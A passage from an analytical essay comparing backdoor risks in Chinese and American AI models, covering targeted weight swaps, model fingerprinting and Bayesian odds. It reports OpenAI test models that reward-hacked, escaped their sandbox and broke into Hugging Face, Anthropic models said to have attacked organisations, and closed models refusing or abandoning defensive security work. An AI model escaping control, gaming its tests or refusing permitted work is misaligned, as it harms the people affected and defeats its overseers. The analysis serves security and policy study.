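| Government with power over the developer | China | United States |

A company that uses DeepSeek's own servers takes on both the risks of a hosted service and the risks of a Chinese model. Lambert had worked at companies that avoided such Chinese services because they couldn't do the necessary legal and compliance checks.

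Semgrep points out that customers can log the prompts and answers of a tool like Claude but can't see whether someone has changed its weights. This risk deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a silent change could target a single customer. A lab that publishes weights gives every customer the same file, so a backdoor aimed at Brindle Freight has to be in everyone's copy, with a trigger that nobody else happens to use. But a closed service ties each request to an account, so a saboteur inside the company could send Brindle Freight's requests to an altered copy of the model for a week, then switch back. The ordinary model would contain no trigger for anyone to find.

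There is no evidence that an American developer has done this. But closed services handle some requests differently for legitimate reasons. Anthropic's Fable 5 came with classifiers (programs that sort requests by subject) and fallbacks for areas such as cybersecurity and biology, according to Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*.

Central control also has an advantage. A closed developer that found a backdoor could remove it for all its customers at once. If Alibaba found one in Qwen, it could publish a corrected version, but many people would keep running old copies, unaware of the problem.

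Outside testing is also much easier with open weights. The US government's testers needed only to download GLM-5.2 to examine it. When OpenAI wanted an independent review of how its agents had behaved in the July break-in, it invited two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who worked at its offices for a total of six days. METR reports in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This was unusually good access, but OpenAI could have refused it, and the reviewers studied the agents' behavior and did not search the weights for triggers.

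An American customer has more recourse against an American developer. The customer can sue a company with offices and assets in the United States, and a court can order that company to hand over training records and internal messages. Those records could show whether somebody planted a flaw on purpose, which the weights alone might never reveal. In the deterrence inequality, this raises a, the chance of proving who was responsible. The customer still needs enough evidence to bring a case, and service contracts usually limit damages.

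Someone harmed by a free copy of Qwen would have a much weaker claim. The usual open licenses disclaim all warranties, and China's Data Security Law requires companies to get official approval before giving foreign courts data stored in China. An American cloud company that hosts Qwen can promise to protect a customer's data, but it can't vouch for training it had no part in.

### China's warning about Claude Code

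Chinese users of American AI have also had a backdoor scare. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the user's computer and sends requests to Claude over the internet. According to Expert Insights' *Anthropic and China Clash Over Reported Security Risks in Claude Code*, a researcher known as Thereallo reported in mid-2026 that Claude Code was secretly sending data about users by "prompt steganography", or hiding information inside ordinary-looking prompts.

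On July 8, a vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry warned of a "backdoor" in Claude Code versions 2.1.91 through 2.1.196. According to the warning, Reuters reported, the program could send a user's location and identity-related identifiers to remote servers without consent. Alibaba listed Claude Code as high-risk software and told employees to stop using all Anthropic products from July 10. It told them to use its own assistant, Qoder, instead, according to Bork in *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code*.

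Anthropic admitted that the mechanism existed but denied that it was a backdoor. The company said the mechanism checked the computer's time zone and whether requests passed through a domain tied to an unsupported region or a known problematic entity, according to AFP's *China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said it was an experiment started in March to stop abuse and distillation, and that the company had since removed it.

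Anthropic had reason to worry about both. It doesn't allow people in China to use its products, but some do so through proxies. In June, it accused people associated with Alibaba of using about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to train Qwen. eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* notes that no public independent audit has shown that the mechanism allowed remote control or the theft of source code.

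This check was hidden, deliberate and designed to single out certain users, and Anthropic has admitted this. Nobody has established all three things about the weaker code or the upload attempt in the Chinese models. The check wasn't in Claude's weights, though, so it wasn't the kind of backdoor that people fear in Qwen. The known harm was modest, since the check mainly identified people who were breaking Anthropic's rules, but users couldn't consent to it because Anthropic concealed it.

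The discovery also supports the skeptics' point about openness. Thereallo could find the mechanism because Claude Code runs on users' own computers. If Anthropic had put a similar check entirely on its servers, users could not have inspected it.

Chinese critics drew the same conclusion about Anthropic that American officials draw about Alibaba. Cai Peng, a partner at the law firm Zhong Lun, called the mechanism a "direct and unacceptable security risk" for any Chinese company and pointed to Anthropic's "hostile" stance toward China. Zhong Lun also wrote Huawei's reassuring opinion on Chinese intelligence law. Anthropic could reply that it was only protecting itself, but a Chinese buyer can no more check that than an American buyer can check Alibaba's good faith.

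### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July break-in raises a different concern about American developers, because nobody at OpenAI intended it. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with some safeguards turned off and no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and broke in to look for them.

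OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model, never meant for release, did most of the damage. In one of the training runs that produced it, agents had increasingly cheated by looking for hidden files and probing network settings. Training then reinforced this behavior. OpenAI thinks that may have contributed to the break-in, which would make the model's behavior an artifact of training.

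OpenAI had the weights, the training data and the model's written reasoning, all of which outsiders lack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet. But the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand how significant this was, and OpenAI measured the rise in cheating only when it reviewed the records afterward. Lambert was right that outsiders can't verify a model without its training data, but this case suggests that even a developer with all of that data may misjudge what its model will do.

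The defenders' experience also counts against closed models. Before Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, Claude Opus and Fable had refused much of the work because their guardrails treated analyzing an attack like launching one, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). Andrew Ng describes a milder case in *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, from his newsletter The Batch. His team asked two closed American tools for a security review of its own open-source project. One stopped early, and the other tried to switch to a less capable model.

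Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in saying so. His company's more careful report, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), says the episode is no argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises defenders to prepare before an attack by choosing and vetting a model they can run themselves. After the emergency was over, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives trusted defenders access to its cybersecurity capabilities.

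In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors but notes that a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the models that refused to help. Using GLM-5.2 was sensible for this job despite the risk of a hidden trigger, because staff could check its findings against the original logs.

### American models that started as Qwen

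The copy of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face ran was hard to classify by country. Brookings reports that Nvidia had compressed it, so an American company had published a model that a Chinese lab had trained.

Cisco, the American networking company, and VAIL, a firm that identifies models by their behavior, studied this kind of mixture in Nvidia's Nemotron models. Nvidia discloses that it made many of them by training Qwen models further, while others started from its own weights or from Meta's Llama. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined whether that ancestry was still detectable in the finished models.

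They used two methods. VAIL gave each model the same text and turned its numerical predictions into a kind of fingerprint. For each Nemotron model, the researchers then found the 100 most similar fingerprints in a catalog of 1,159 models. Cisco compared the weights themselves and took the 15 closest matches from a catalog of 184. If a Qwen origin left no trace, Qwen models should be about as common among the closest matches as in the whole catalog. They were considerably more common:

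| Starting point of the Nemotron models | Qwen's share of closest matches, by behavior | Qwen's share of closest matches, by weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 28.1 percent | 20.9 percent |
| Nvidia's own weights | 20.4 percent | 11.9 percent |
| Llama | 3.9 percent | 0 percent |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalog | 14.9 percent | 12.0 percent |

Google's models, which have no known Qwen ancestry, matched Qwen no more often than expected by chance. The Nemotron models that began with Nvidia's own weights behaved somewhat like Qwen, even though their weights didn't resemble Qwen's. This might be because Nvidia has used Qwen to generate training data, but the study can't separate that from other causes.

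These averages are much less useful for identifying a single model. When models were compared by behavior, Qwen's share of the closest matches ranged from 0 to 54 percent across individual Qwen-based models. When they were compared by weights, its share ranged from 7 to 33 percent, both for Qwen-based models and for those built on Nvidia's own weights. The researchers could sort the models into groups only because Nvidia had disclosed their origins. A company might therefore be able to hide a Chinese base model from these methods, at least some of the time.

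The study didn't look for backdoors, but it matters here because a rule against Chinese vendors would allow a Nemotron model made from Qwen, even though that model could have inherited a backdoor. The same rule would forbid a self-hosted Qwen model, which Alibaba can't update or observe. Cisco argues that a country label helps with jurisdiction and accountability but doesn't establish technical independence. It advises buyers to ask vendors which weights they started from, which models generated their training data, and who can still access or update the product.

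It is even harder to check which models a closed product was built from, because outsiders can't compare its weights with those of other models. Cursor's coding model, for example, started from the Chinese model Kimi. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* adds that Western labs train models to imitate Chinese ones and use Chinese models to generate training data.

### Equal ignorance and unequal odds

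Even if both kinds of model were equally hard to check, they could still differ in how likely they are to contain a backdoor. Bayes' rule makes this easy to see when written in terms of odds. After a search that finds nothing, the odds that a model has a backdoor are

(p / (1 − p)) × (1 − d)

where p is the probability before the search and d is the detection probability. If d is the same for two models, the search lowers both sets of odds by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Suppose an American defense contractor starts with 2 percent for a Chinese model and 0.5 percent for a closed American one, and that d is 10 percent for both. The failed searches lower these figures to about 1.8 and 0.45 percent. The Chinese model is still four times as likely to have a backdoor.

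Openness should give the Chinese model a higher d, which helps it a little. With a d of 20 percent for the Chinese model and 5 percent for the American one, the probabilities become about 1.6 and 0.48 percent. The Chinese model's d would have to rise to about 77 percent to make them equal, far more than anyone can justify for a narrow trigger in a large model. These inputs are invented, but they show why "you can't verify either one" isn't enough to conclude that the models are equally risky. The contractor also needs a reason to think that p is the same for both.

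An American defense contractor has good reasons to think closed American models are easier to trust than Chinese ones. China's intelligence services have an obvious motive to get into its systems, and the National Intelligence Law and government pressure would make it hard for a Chinese lab to refuse to help them. House Homeland Security Committee members and their partner committee wrote that the developers of such models increasingly "answer to Beijing". An American company has more room to resist its government. In 2016, Apple publicly fought a court order to help the FBI unlock an iPhone, and the government dropped the case after getting into the phone another way.

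A bank in Shanghai could reason the same way and reach the opposite conclusion. The CIA co-owned Crypto AG, and the NSA designed the suspect random number generator, so the bank has better historical evidence against American suppliers than the contractor has against Chinese AI labs. Anthropic also added a hidden check aimed at users in China. The bank might reasonably give Claude a higher p than Qwen.

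Europeans may care more about losing access. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 became available, the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for all customers, including Americans. The government lifted the restriction on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bork quotes Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, who warned that a country relying on foreign technology could "have the plug pulled overnight".

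A hospital in Lyon with its own copy of Kimi would not have had that problem. But it would still depend on China for newer versions, and the House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Many such countries want American technology that doesn't expose them to either "abrupt policy shifts in Washington" or China's political system, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it*.

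### Suspicion of both

If the skeptics' comparison is sound, it can justify checking American models more carefully as well as it can justify relaxing about Chinese ones. Tech Policy Press argues that any reason the government has for overseeing safety controls on closed models also applies to open ones. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) treats what models can do as more pressing than which country leads. According to Just Security, Anthropic reported after OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had escaped onto the internet and attacked three organizations, and neither company noticed its models' attacks as they happened.

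Park and Shih still think Western models are probably better for highly sensitive work, even though they write in their title that nobody's hands are clean. They doubt that any vendor will tell buyers much about its training data, so they recommend protections outside the model.

One such protection is to have a model from one country review code written by a model from another. Using the contractor's starting estimates of 2 and 0.5 percent, the chance that both models had a backdoor would be only 1 in 10,000 if the two risks were independent. The reviewer would still have to be good at spotting ordinary security mistakes. The two models also couldn't share a base model, since a Nemotron model made from Qwen might have the same flaw it was supposed to catch.
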